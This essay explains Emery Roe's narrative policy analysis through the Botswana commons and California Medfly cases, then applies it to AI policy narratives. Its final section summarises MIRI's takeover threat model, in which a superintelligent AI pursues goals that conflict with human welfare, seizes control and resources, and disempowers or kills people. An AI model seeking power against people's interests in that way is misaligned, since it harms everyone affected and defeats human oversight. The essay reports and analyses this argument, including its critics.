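# Emery Roe's narrative policy analysis and the stories told in AI policy

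## What a policy story is and what it does for decision makers

Narrative policy analysis is a method for studying public disputes through the stories the parties tell about them. Emery Roe, a practising policy analyst at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it in the late 1980s and presented it in the book *Narrative Policy Analysis* (1994). Roe designed it for disputes in which the facts are uncertain, the issue is connected to many others and the parties disagree sharply, as in much of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI).

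When the book came out, Roe coordinated environmental and natural resource activities at Berkeley's College of Natural Resources. Many of the book's cases come from that field, including a fruit fly infestation in California, toxic irrigation water in the San Joaquin Valley, and global warming. Others concern animal experiments, Native American burial remains, national budgets and rural development in poor countries. The conventional tools of policy analysis, drawn from economics, statistics, law, organization theory and public management, worked poorly on all of them. A cost-benefit calculation, for instance, needs a list of likely effects and some agreement about which of them count as benefits, and on some issues the analyst has neither. Roe (1989) therefore concluded in *Narrative analysis for the policy analyst* that if all the analyst knows about an issue is the stories policymakers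 use to describe it, the analyst should analyze those stories.

Roe turned to literary theory for that. Structuralist critics study how the parts of a narrative fit together, whatever its subject, and poststructuralist critics look for what a text leaves out or leaves unresolved. The book requires no knowledge of either school. Roe wanted to make intractable problems tractable enough for economists, lawyers and managers to work on them again.

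### Uncertainty, complexity and polarization

The 1994 book is about disputes that meet these three conditions. Roe briefly defined the first two, and a concept close to the third, in *Making the Most of Mess* (2013), a study of how control room operators and other professionals keep vital services running. Many of its examples come from the 2008 financial crisis.

An issue is uncertain when its causes are unclear or hard to grasp. In 2008, for example, senior executives had never lived through a comparable crisis, so they had no experience to help them judge their firms' prospects.

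A policy issue is complex when its elements are more numerous, more varied and more dependent on one another than before. Banks had sold bundles of mortgage securities backed by thousands of home loans across the United States. The bundles spread risk only if the loans did not default together, and a nationwide fall in house prices could cause a large share of them to default at once.

The 2013 book's third term is "disputed", which means that people take different positions on an issue because it is uncertain, complex and unfinished. For example, the investor Warren Buffett called derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) weapons of mass destruction. The economist Robert Shiller answered in 2003 that they were just another form of risk management.

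Polarization is harder to resolve than the disagreement between Buffett and Shiller. Later events could provide evidence about their question, and those of 2008 did. In a polarized conflict, the parties hold opposed positions and have no shared basis for settling them. Animal experimentation is an example. A list of the medical treatments that experiments have made possible will not persuade someone who believes animals have a right not to be used in this way, because that person never claimed the experiments were useless.

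### The definition

A policy narrative, or policy story, is a scenario or argument that underwrites and stabilizes the assumptions people need to make policy on an issue of this kind. It gives people a reason to accept those assumptions and to keep relying on them while other things remain in doubt. A scenario has a beginning, a middle and an end, and an argument has premises and a conclusion. A list of objections to somebody else's plan, which Roe calls a nonstory, has neither structure, and decision makers can't conclude from it what to do.

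Roe later changed the wording to say that policy narratives stabilize decision making itself, for issues of high complexity, uncertainty, incompleteness and conflict. "Conflict" is broader than polarization, since it includes disputes between people who still share some ground. An issue is incomplete when efforts to deal with it have stopped halfway, as when a legislature passes half of a banking reform and then loses interest. The change from "assumptions" to "decision making" matters more for anyone using the idea. The 1994 wording is better for analyzing a story because it directs the analyst to particular beliefs, which can be listed and sometimes checked. The later wording directs attention to whether officials can keep making decisions, which they may do based on beliefs that nobody has listed.

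In 2013, Roe also acknowledged a difficulty related to incompleteness. Stories have endings, but people in the middle of a policy mess do not know how their efforts will end. A policy story therefore supplies an ending that officials can plan toward before the outcome is known, though they can be badly wrong about it.

Roe argues that people in rural development accept policy stories because their work is uncertain and they cope by telling stories that "simplify the ambiguity". Maxwell quotes this explanation with approval in *Six characters (and a few more) in search of an author*. Shanahan (2012), in *What's in a narrative*, more bluntly calls the alternative to such stories policy paralysis.

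### The tragedy of the commons in Botswana

One of the four case studies in *Development narratives, or making the best of blueprint development* (Roe, 1991) is about a story that the biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 30 worth of damage to the grass, and the ten herders share that damage equally. The owner gains 10 and loses only 3, so he adds the cow, even though the group as a whole ends up 20 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture they depend on.

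In the Botswana version, overstocking and overgrazing were turning rangeland into desert, and private ownership would curb the damage. The tellers were people who design development projects and the organizations they work for. Their story held four assumptions steady:

- the range is deteriorating;
- too many animals are the cause;
- there are too many animals because the land is shared;
- a private owner would keep the herd to what the land can carry.

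Grant all four, and a government may start dividing up the land without a detailed study of each district.

This breakdown applies Roe's definition to the case, and people in Botswana may never have stated the four assumptions in order. Claisse and Delvenne raise this objection to policy studies in general, arguing that what people say about policy becomes a narrative when an analyst arranges it as one. The objection is fair, and analysts should therefore show who said what. But the assumptions are still part of the case for privatization, since a privatization policy makes little sense without them.

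The evidence was consistent with the story's first assumption but cast doubt on the other three. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, written by a student about Roe's article, researchers found no correlation between privatization and better range. Land under government or communal management was in better condition in the dry season. This did not show that communal tenure was the remedy, because the decline turned out to depend on rainfall and competing uses of the land rather than on who owned it.

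Scholars have also criticized Hardin's general argument. *The drama of the commons* (2002) credits it with stimulating much research but finds that it describes reality only in special situations. *The Tragedy of "The Tragedy of the Commons"*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, calls it "widely influential but fundamentally incorrect" for a different reason. The article attributes the trouble to rights of use that exclude nobody, which it treats as one of several restrictions on private ownership. The two criticisms differ on private title, the issue that mattered in Botswana. The field evidence does not support private title, while the property rights argument blames limits on it, so an official persuaded by both that Hardin was wrong would still not know what to do about the range.

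### Why people keep a story after its refutation

Roe explains from the official's position why project designers kept using the commons story after it was refuted. They had relied on it to understand what was going on and decide what to do next, and the refutation left them with no replacement. A critic who replies that causes vary from site to site may well be right, but is in effect asking for more research, and the official has a budget to spend this year. Roe therefore advised looking first for ways to improve or supersede such stories, rather than trying to overthrow them by calling for more local study. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare summary, Botswana lacked an equally "straightforward narrative that tells a better story".

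Failed projects may not help the critic either. Roe later argued that when projects based on a development story fail, people become more uncertain, and so more in need of some story that explains what is happening.

Policy stories also affect what officials notice. Lowndes (2016), in *Storytelling and narrative in policymaking*, draws on the policy scholar Giandomenico Majone, who treats evidence as information that somebody has selected to support a point in an argument. On this view stories come before evidence, because people need a story to know which facts to look for. A designer who thinks in terms of herd sizes will collect data on herd sizes, while rainfall records may sit in another ministry's files without anyone treating them as evidence about grazing policy.

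Jeremy Swift, one of the herding specialists Shanahan interviewed, goes further, saying that scientific facts are falsifiable and narratives are not. That seems too strong. "Private title improves the range" is a testable claim, and it failed the test in Botswana, although the test could not give the government a different plan.

A rival explanation is that stories last because people profit from them. The same student summary describes research by Jain and Moore on small-loan programmes that copy the Grameen model from Bangladesh. The programmes present themselves as Grameen copies because international donors like the model, however poorly it fits local conditions. People who stood to gain private grazing land could have had a similar reason to repeat Hardin's argument. Roe's account does not rule this out, but the two explanations lead to different advice. A better story should displace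 the old one if officials keep it because they need a basis for action, but may change nothing if they keep it because powerful people profit from it. Roe's support for the first view comes from case studies, which are good at showing how a story can outlast the evidence against it but much weaker at showing how often a rival story succeeds where criticism has failed.

### The replacement

Roe proposed a better story about herding in *A New Policy Narrative for Pastoralism* (2020), almost thirty years after the article on Botswana, and extended it in *Rethinking pastoralists' development from their perspective of disasters-averted* (2026). Pastoralists are people who live by herding livestock, often over long distances. In the new story they resemble the operators of an electricity grid. Rain, pasture and prices vary in ways that herders can neither predict nor control, so they widen their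 options by moving to another watering point, finding other grazing or feed, or drawing on relatives who work in town. If this goes well, the household's living stays fairly steady, and a number of disasters do not happen. Using terms from infrastructure management, Roe describes this as meeting high variance in inputs with high variance in processes to produce low and stable variance in outputs.

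This is a complete story, and different actions follow from it. Governments would assess how well herders can manage the range to avert disasters, instead of counting animals per hectare, and would try to put a money value on the losses avoided. Schemes that give herders new animals after a drought, which critics attack for returning livestock to poor land, would count as buffer stocks, like the reserves of grain or oil that experts routinely recommend.

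Roe acknowledges that not every herding system works this way and that herders make mistakes, and the 2020 paper offered the story partly so that others could find out how robust it is. The new story also shifts attention somewhat from the original concern. An official worried about bare ground learns that roads, dams and power plants do more environmental damage than herds do, which may be true but doesn't solve the problem of bare ground. The new story has not displaced the old one so far, which suggests that a better story, though perhaps necessary for getting rid of a bad one, is not sufficient. In 2026 Roe still described the disasters that herders avert as largely overlooked in policy.

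### Stories that may be true

A policy story can be true or false. The story behind the 1987 Montreal Protocol had a beginning, a middle and an end: certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments would phase them out, and the layer would recover. It stabilized many governments' assumptions, and it was also well supported by evidence. Other stories are true in one place and false in another. As Shanahan notes, the belief that bigger farms are more efficient may hold on uniform land in a stable climate but mislead badly where water and pasture appear in unpredictable patches.

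The usual approach is to check a story's claims where possible, as researchers did with privatization in Botswana. Roe's proposal concerns the claims whose truth nobody can yet determine. Because the analyst can't compare these stories with the facts, he or she compares them with one another. In the 1989 article, this produced a narrower question. The stories differed in the perceptions of risk they contained, and conventional analysts know how to study risk. Roe (2023), in *When Complex is as Simple as it Gets*, adds the standard that a recast issue should be easier to act on without denying its complexity.

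Both halves of that standard are needed. Judged only on ease of action, the commons story would do very well, because it gave project designers a clear diagnosis and a remedy they could apply across a whole country. But it fails the other half because it left out rainfall.

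## Roe's procedure, worked through the California fruit fly dispute

Roe's procedure for recasting an issue has four steps. The analyst starts with what the parties have said and written and tries to end with a problem that an economist or a risk assessor could take on.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the dominant stories | Interviews, testimony, reports, press coverage | The complete accounts that officials rely on when they act |
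| 2. Identify the nonstories and counterstories | The rest of the same material | Critiques that offer nothing to act on, and complete rival accounts |
| 3. Compare the two sets | The results of steps 1 and 2 | A metanarrative |
| 4. Ask whether the metanarrative makes the problem easier for conventional policy analysis | The metanarrative and the ordinary tools of analysis | A question those tools can answer, or a reason to try again |

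A counterstory has its own beginning, middle and end and supports a different course of action from the dominant story, whereas a nonstory only criticizes the dominant story. The analyst builds a metanarrative by comparing the opposed positions, explaining how people can hold all of them at once, and restating the problem.

Roe's 1989 article and the third chapter of the 1994 book both apply this procedure to California's fight against the Mediterranean fruit fly, or Medfly. The facts below come from a separate paper by Roe, *A Case Study of the 1980/82 Medfly Controversy in California*, which draws on recollections, some candid and some self-serving, that the main participants gave at a Berkeley seminar series. That paper doesn't sort the material into the four steps, so the sorting here is a reconstruction guided by the 1989 article's conclusion about perceptions of risk.

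### What the dispute was about

In June 1980, Medflies turned up in traps in Los Angeles and Santa Clara counties. The fly's larvae live in fruit, which California exports in large quantities. The state set up a Medfly Project, run jointly with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and a committee of scientists to advise it. Crews stripped fruit from trees, applied pesticide locally and released male flies sterilized with radiation. Wild females that mate with sterile males lay eggs that never hatch.

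This ground programme seemed to work in Los Angeles, but in Santa Clara the infested area grew from about 150 to over 200 square miles that autumn. USDA officials wanted to spray the area from the air with bait containing the insecticide malathion. Environmental groups, city councils, local doctors and some of the project's own scientific advisers objected, and the state postponed the spraying. A fresh outbreak followed in June 1981. On July 8, Governor Jerry Brown announced a bigger ground programme. The US Secretary of Agriculture then threatened to quarantine the state's fruit, and on July 10 Brown ordered aerial spraying. Officials declared the fly eradicated in September 1982, after governments had spent over $100 million.

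There was no widely accepted scientific reason to prefer either programme. Traps could show that adult flies were present, but not how many larvae were in the fruit or pupae in the soil. Technicians couldn't tell the sterile flies they had released from wild ones. The 1981 outbreak might have come from badly sterilized flies, flies that had survived the winter or poor monitoring, and project staff never found out which.

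### The dominant story

The case for aerial spraying was a complete story. In it, the fly was spreading faster than ground crews could stop it and threatened the state's agriculture, and malathion would eradicate it and keep export markets open. Growers and many USDA officials told this story from early on, and the project's managers and advisory committee eventually did too. The press repeated the story's warnings. Retro Report's *The Fly That Quarantined California and Pitted Environmentalists Against Farmers* includes a 1981 broadcast calling the infestation "potentially the greatest economic disaster California has ever faced".

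An analyst needs a way to decide which stories are dominant, and an appendix of Roe's book covers the prevalence of stories in the Medfly controversy. Counting helps because the most publicized account may not be the most common. Newspapers described residents shooting at aircraft, but when two researchers telephoned 126 randomly chosen residents of a sprayed town in Santa Clara County, 81% accepted aerial spraying. The survey took place after spraying had begun, so it can't show what residents thought during the earlier protests, but it does suggest that the organized participants were more polarized than the people they spoke for.

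Three tools helped supporters of spraying act on their story. They had agreed in advance which trap finds would count as an outbreak bad enough to spray, though they admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. They used a computer model of the fly's life cycle to explain how it could survive a Santa Clara winter, which earlier research had ruled out. The federal co-manager called the model "a godsend" because it made the project's claims acceptable to Japan, Florida and other buyers. They also had a written protocol for how the spraying would proceed. Roe argues that these tools let people who were willing to spray act as if they knew whether the facts warranted it.

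### The nonstory and the counterstories

Much of the opposition was a nonstory, because it criticized the state's estimate of the cancer risk without proposing what officials should do about the infestation. California's health department had estimated that malathion spraying gave an exposed infant about a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. Some of the department's own staff doubted the method, and newspapers reported their doubts. Critics also said that the estimate assumed too few sprayings and ignored uneven doses and unusually sensitive people.

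The ground programme was itself a counterstory, in which sterile males would make the wild population die out and aerial spraying would be unnecessary. Its supporters had trouble showing that it was working. A statistician told the head of quality control to sample 10% of the sterile flies. The project was receiving 68 million flies a day, and she calculated that the job would take one technician 262 years. A scientific adviser explained that researchers test bait sprays by counting dead flies, which gives yes-or-no answers, while data on sterile flies are variable and always leave a trade-off.

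Some environmentalists told another counterstory, in which California would live with the fly, as most of the world does, and keep its numbers below the level that does economic harm. Growers had a strong reason to reject this, because other states and countries required eradication before they would accept the fruit.

In the 1989 article, Roe argued that a complete story with supporting subplots can look more credible than a critique, and that the opponents might have been more persuasive with a fuller alternative. The sterile fly programme complicates this argument because it was an alternative with an ending but lacked evidence in a form that managers could use. Completing a story may therefore take laboratories and computer models as well as a better plot, and the two sides did not have equal access to those tools.

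### Comparing them

Both camps treated uncertainty as a reason to avoid the risk they feared most. Supporters of spraying thought waiting was too dangerous because the size of the infestation was unknown, while opponents thought spraying was too dangerous because the health effects of malathion were unknown. They could both be right, because the risks were different and fell on different people. A grower could lose an export market, and a family under the flight path could breathe in the insecticide.

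This suggests a metanarrative similar to Roe's 1989 conclusion that the parties were arguing about which risks to run and who should bear them. The problem then becomes how to compare the risks of the two programmes on the same terms, which the argument over malathion had largely failed to do. The ground programme also used pesticides. Two of them, diazinon and fenthion, were potentially far more hazardous than malathion, but the programme's supporters seem never to have assessed them.

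One opponent, a representative of the main environmental group, did make part of the comparison, realizing that a quarantine would mean fumigating fruit with ethylene dibromide, a much more potent carcinogen than malathion. The representative personally favoured dropping the group's opposition to aerial spraying, but the group kept opposing it. Many members objected to the spraying, and they were its main source of money.

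### What conventional analysis could do with it

An analyst could start from the health department's cancer estimate. If 50,000 infants lived in the spray zone, a one-in-a-million risk to each would mean 0.05 expected cancers, or about a one-in-twenty chance of a single case. To make use of that figure, the analyst would also need comparable figures for the ground pesticides and the fumigant, and an estimate of the growers' losses under each programme.

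The telephone survey gives some independent support for making risk the issue. Residents' acceptance of spraying depended mainly on how dangerous they thought it was to health and the environment. Political ideology and confidence in experts affected acceptance indirectly, by shaping those perceptions.

The restatement could not have changed the decision, because Roe's article came out seven years after the eradication. Roe claimed that conventional analysis could have contributed to a resolution, but the federal co-manager judged that agribusiness pressure on the Secretary of Agriculture triggered the spraying. So the case shows that the procedure can extract an answerable question from a finished dispute, but it is much less clear whether the parties would have cared about the answer in July 1981. The fight also continued in California, and the Los Angeles Times' *California transplant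 has been a destroyer of agriculture and scourge of politicians* (2024) describes a struggle lasting 50 years.

### Compromise, consensus and grand narratives

A compromise over the Medfly would have given each side part of what it wanted, perhaps by spraying a smaller area. A consensus would have required both sides to agree on whether malathion was safe. Under the metanarrative, growers could still fear quarantines and residents could still fear malathion, but both had a reason to want the same comparison of risks.

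Later users of the method don't always distinguish compromise from a change in how people see the problem. Inderberg and Bailey (2019), in *Changing the Record*, applied the method to New Zealand's emissions trading scheme and called compromise central to it. They describe deals in which a government adjusts its emissions target in exchange for industry's cooperation. Such a trade between positions can succeed without anyone seeing the problem differently.

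Their case also contains material for a metanarrative in Roe's stricter sense. Defenders of a cautious policy told a story about New Zealand as a small trading country that barely affects the climate, and it produced only 0.17% of the world's gross emissions in 2014. Their opponents wanted deeper cuts at home, and the country ranked 21st globally for emissions per person. Agriculture, mainly livestock, accounted for about half of national emissions, so an analyst could restate the problem as how to cut livestock emissions without driving production overseas, which economists and agricultural scientists know how to start working on.

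Roe's term "metanarrative" is also easy to confuse with the same word in postmodern theory. There, a metanarrative or "grand narrative" is a story, such as the progress of reason, that a whole civilization uses to justify its knowledge and institutions. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard made the idea famous in 1979 by defining the postmodern as disbelief in such stories. Roe's metanarrative covers one controversy and may be useful only for a while. Claisse and Delvenne (2011), in *The tell-tale heart of political science*, apply Roe's word to the belief that innovation brings development to poorer countries, which is much closer to Lyotard's meaning.

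### When no metanarrative appears

Some comparisons produce no metanarrative. Roe devotes two chapters of the book, on global warming and on Native American burial remains, to other models of narrative analysis. In the burial remains controversy, the parties judged by conflicting criteria, and Roe used what the chapter calls intertextual evaluation. In literary theory, an intertextual reading interprets one text through its relations to others. If a museum values a skeleton as evidence and a tribe regards it as an ancestor, an analyst would compare the two evaluations to find where their criteria differ. An official would at least learn that more data about the skeleton won't settle the dispute.

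### Two analysts, two metanarratives

An obvious objection to the procedure is that another analyst could compare the same stories and reach a different result, which is easy to do with the Medfly dispute. Environmentalists said the fly could harm only a small part of California's agriculture, and growers feared enormous losses. Both could be right, because the growers' estimated $40 million in losses came from quarantines and rejected shipments. An analyst who began there would give the problem to trade lawyers and ask what proof, short of eradication, importers might accept that fruit was clean. That is a good question, but it has little to do with the relative toxicity of pesticides.

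The policy scholar Michel van Eeten has replied that the analyst needs a metanarrative that makes progress possible, not the single correct one. An account that dismisses the opponents of spraying as hysterical would still fail, because it leaves out the health department's own doubts. But the toxicology and trade versions both pass, so an agency with money for one study would have to choose between them on other grounds.

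Analysts can also reduce their influence over the earlier steps. Van Eeten has used Q-sorts, in which participants rank a set of statements and a statistical procedure groups those who rank them similarly. Inderberg and Bailey interviewed 23 people and sent them the transcripts for approval. Their approval guards against misquotation, but it doesn't test whether the two narratives the researchers assembled from the transcripts are the right ones.

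### The power of the person who restates the problem

An analyst who restates other people's conflict also decides which parts of it to keep. The political theorist Frank Fischer objected in 2003 that the analyst usually builds the metanarrative without involving the people in the dispute.

The Medfly metanarrative restates the dispute as one about risk, which favours people who already think in those terms, even if the analyst intends to slight nobody. The project's state co-manager believed that Governor Brown thought spraying people with pesticide was wrong, whatever the results of the analysis, and a table of comparative cancer risks leaves out that belief.

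One reply is to let the parties do the restating. A water utility in the Illawarra region of New South Wales planned a treatment plant beside a residential area, and a neighbourhood group denied that the region's water needed treatment. In workshops, the opponents heard from people whose tap water had been dirty for years, and accepted that a plant was necessary. The people with dirty water came to oppose a site near anyone's home. In one workshop, 19 of the 23 participants voted for central treatment and none for the residential site. The participants reached this position without prompting from the facilitators.

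It worked partly because the utility's manager had agreed to accept the result of the consultation. The USDA did not offer to do this. After aerial spraying began, it replaced the chairman of the Medfly advisory committee and added several of its own people. One member recalled being told, "I don't care what you decide you're going to recommend."

Roe answers that comparing stories exposes unequal power. If one side has a complete story and the other has only objections, the analyst should ask whether the weaker side lacked information or staff. Inderberg and Bailey similarly say the method examines how storylines project power. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to describe a conflict, but a party that can get its way without a shared account of the problem still has little reason to accept one.

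### Testable hypotheses and the Narrative Policy Framework

The remaining objection is that the method yields no hypotheses that could turn out to be wrong. If a metanarrative fails to help, its author can always say that the parties weren't ready for it. Inderberg and Bailey trace this objection to the political scientist Paul Sabatier in 2000. Michael Jones and Mark McBeth complained more broadly in 2010 that policy scholars had largely avoided studying narratives empirically, and Claisse and Delvenne agree.

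Parts of the procedure can be tested. Two people can code the same documents separately and see whether they find the same dominant story. An experiment could test Roe's claim that a complete alternative persuades better than a critique. The claim that a metanarrative makes a dispute easier to handle is harder to test, because that would require comparing many disputes, some with a metanarrative and some without. A single case like the Medfly dispute isn't enough.

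Jones and McBeth's response was the Narrative Policy Framework, a research programme that breaks policy stories into standard parts and tests hypotheses about the stories' effects. The parts are a setting, a plot, characters (such as heroes, villains and victims) and a moral, usually the policy the teller wants. In *The Science of Stories*, Jones, Shanahan and McBeth (2014) present studies at three levels: individuals, the groups that compete over policy, and the wider culture. A typical hypothesis is that a group that thinks it is losing will tell stories that draw more people into the conflict. Researchers can test this by coding the group's press releases. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) credit Roe with important insights into policy narratives but regard systematic work on the role of these narratives as still limited.

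Researchers could use the framework to test whether people accept spraying against the Medfly more readily after reading a story that casts the fly as the villain than after reading a plain list of facts. Roe's procedure can't measure that. But coding heroes and villains would not have revealed that the supporters of the ground programme hadn't assessed their own pesticides.

The two approaches also suit different clients. *Mastering the art of the narrative* (Jones and Crow, 2018) explains how to assemble the parts of a story to give it the best chance of influencing policy, which is useful to a grower or an environmental group. But if both had followed this advice in 1981, Governor Brown would still have faced the same choice, even though both stories would have been better.

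## The stories of competition, disruption and catastrophe in AI policy

In the Medfly dispute, California officials had one dominant story to accept or reject. AI policy involves many more decisions in many countries, and officials rely on different stories for different decisions. At least three of these stories are complete enough to count as policy narratives in Roe's sense. The table applies Roe's first step to them.

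| Story | Beginning | Middle | End | Policies it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival state makes rapid progress in AI | States race, because the leader will gain economic and military power | Our country leads and stays secure, or falls behind | Chip subsidies, export controls, fewer rules for domestic companies |
| Disruption | AI arrives as a new industrial revolution | It changes industries and jobs whether or not people are ready | Countries that adapt prosper, and the rest decline | Retraining, school reform, research funding, help for small firms |
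| Catastrophe | Companies build AI more capable than people without knowing how to control its goals | The AI acts against human interests, and people can't stop it | Humanity loses control or dies out, unless governments halt development in time | Bans, pauses, limits on computing power |

Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues sort the material differently, into four narratives, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). One is about existential risk, one favours rapid development, one is about present harms such as deepfakes, and one tries to balance long-term and immediate risks. None is mainly about rivalry between states, although that rivalry matters a great deal to governments.

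### Competition

President Trump's 2025 executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" contains a short version of the competition story. It commits the United States to "act decisively to retain global leadership". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read the order as treating regulation mainly as a possible hindrance to American supremacy.

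Anyone who acts on this story has to take several uncertain things for granted:

- leadership in AI brings lasting economic and military advantages;
- the rival will keep going whatever we do;
- the supply of advanced chips largely decides who leads;
- rules on domestic companies mostly slow them down.

The US Department of Defense made a strong case for the story in its 2018 AI strategy, which Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) quote at length in *Talking AI into Being*. The department warned that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete defence systems, weaker alliances and less access to markets. A supporter could add that holding back is the worse mistake, because a state that invests too much in AI wastes money, but one that invests too little may never catch up.

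### From AlphaGo to the CHIPS Act

Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces the US-China version of this story to the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Over 200 million people watched. Go has great prestige in China, and computer scientists had not expected a machine to master it soon. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the Chinese authorities banned live coverage. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

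The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into expanding its space programme. Boine argues that the comparison led Americans to project their own memories of that mobilization onto China. In October 2018 *Wired* magazine published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", which cited Lee.

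The story then entered official policy. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that the Go defeat had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. It acknowledged that the contest with China differed from the space race, in which the two sides had worked in parallel. It also warned that the country depended on Taiwan for advanced chips, and recommended large federal investment in domestic factories. In 2022, Congress passed the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which included $52 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Separate legislation authorized up to $2 billion a year in military aid to Taiwan from 2023 to 2027.

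Boine thinks the story helped produce the race it described. China's 2017 plan never mentioned the United States or a cold war. Many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, starting with Canada, but American officials reacted to the Chinese plan in particular. They then adopted measures to contain China, which probably gave Beijing more reason to develop its own technology. A leaked White House presentation, for example, had proposed that the United States and its allies build a 5G network that excluded China.

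The evidence supports a weaker claim than this. Chinese planners already had a competition story of their own, even if it named no opponent. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the same 2017 plan describing AI as "a new focus of international competition" and warning that developed countries were pursuing it to protect their national security. The case for chip factories doesn't depend entirely on the race either, since the commission also worried that a natural disaster could interrupt supplies from Taiwan. Showing that Beijing would have done less if the Americans had talked differently would require evidence from Chinese officials.

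The history shows that the story influenced what American officials paid attention to. They chose to respond to one national plan out of many, and the comparison with the Cold War made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) makes the related argument that clashing national narratives hinder international coordination on AI.

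If Boine is even partly right, the most doubtful assumption is that the rival will keep going whatever the United States does. China's effort would depend partly on American policy, and an official who wanted to stay ahead would have to count the extra Chinese investment as a drawback of containment.

### Disruption

Bareis and Katzenbach compared 14 documents on AI from the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them published between 2017 and 2020. The four governments have very different politics, but all presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive. China's planners wrote that it would "profoundly change human society and life". President Macron of France said the revolution was already happening, not 50 or 60 years away. Other officials described AI as the latest in a line of successes. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, for example,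 compared it to American oil and medicine.

Some governments applied the story to jobs, in passages quoted in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026). The Finnish government warned of a "threat of large-scale unemployment". The German government wrote that the division of labour between people and machines would have to be renegotiated, and that developers should consult workers about new applications. The Czech government called for schools to teach skills for the future labour market instead of the current one.

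The disruption story often appears in the same documents as the competition story. A German technology strategy, for instance, predicted that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow". The danger in the competition story comes from a rival, whereas a country in the disruption story could suffer mass unemployment even if it had no rivals.

Officials who plan around disruption assume that AI will arrive whatever their government decides, that it will change a large share of jobs, and that people can learn new skills in time. The case for planning this way may be strongest in small countries. Iceland and Malta can't stop American or Chinese companies from developing AI, so for them its arrival is close to inevitable. Retraining workers and changing school curricula take years, so a ministry that waits for unemployment to rise before it starts will be too late for the first people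 who lose their jobs.

The claim of inevitability is harder to defend for the countries where the companies are based. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells an older example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester. As large farms adopted it, the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organization representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. The case supports the claim that a new technology can eliminate a great many jobs, but it also shows that people decided to develop and pay for this one. Many observers nonetheless dismissed its opponents as hostile to progress.

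The strategies' warnings about work were forecasts, since the governments wrote them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI has spread widely since. Leach cites a McKinsey figure, reported in 2025, that around 78% of American businesses used AI for at least one purpose. That fits the claim that AI is arriving, but it is weak evidence about jobs, because a firm that uses AI to draft emails may not dismiss anyone. Employment and pay in particular occupations are a better test. Even a large fall in employment wouldn't show that governments had no choice, but governments that believe they have none ask how to adapt to AI instead of whether to deploy it somewhere.

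Bareis and Katzenbach find it inconsistent that the governments described AI as an unstoppable force and then called for strong national leadership to shape it. One could reply that the technology's arrival is fixed but its consequences are not. In that case, though, the story gives a government a reason to act but no particular policy. Germany emphasized manufacturing, the Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to innovation, and China's planners hoped to use AI to monitor the public and maintain social stability. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once governments fund these plans, the futures described in them become harder to abandon.

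### Catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, tells the catastrophe story in *The Problem* (2025), a text that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze in detail. MIRI argues that leading companies are trying to build AI that pursues goals because such systems are economically useful. In its account, a system more intelligent than people would probably have goals that conflict with human welfare, and it would seek control and resources to achieve them. People would then lose power or die, either because the AI removed them as obstacles or as a side effect of its other actions. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" that would let them halt development before this happens.

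A US bill fits the story closely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to a description in *Reason* magazine that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Banning precursors makes sense if the danger begins as soon as a superintelligent system exists, because a law that covered only finished systems would apply too late.

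To support such a ban, a legislator has to assume that AI far more capable than people is possible and may come soon, that its developers will not be able to control its goals, and that governments can detect and stop anyone who builds it anyway. Supporters' strongest argument for acting on these assumptions is that the mistake of building such an AI could not be undone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody could study a failure that left the AI in control. Supporters conclude that a government shouldn't wait for proof of the danger, because that proof would come only with the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

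Some of the story can be checked now. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Boine reports that many people in AI safety took this to mean that continued growth would eventually produce AI as capable as humans. Some researchers who think such AI is possible doubt that growth alone will produce it. Even if it does, the story also depends on what the systems would try to do and whether anyone could stop them.

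The link between computing power and danger has already influenced policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied special rules above 10²⁶ computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this treats risk as a matter of scale and neglects harms that depend on how people use a system. Their broader criticism is that MIRI presents the off switch as the only workable response, so governments seem to have to choose between halting development and losing control. They would rather have regulators monitor systems continuously and adjust the rules as they learn. Someone who accepts MIRI's story would reply that this works only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

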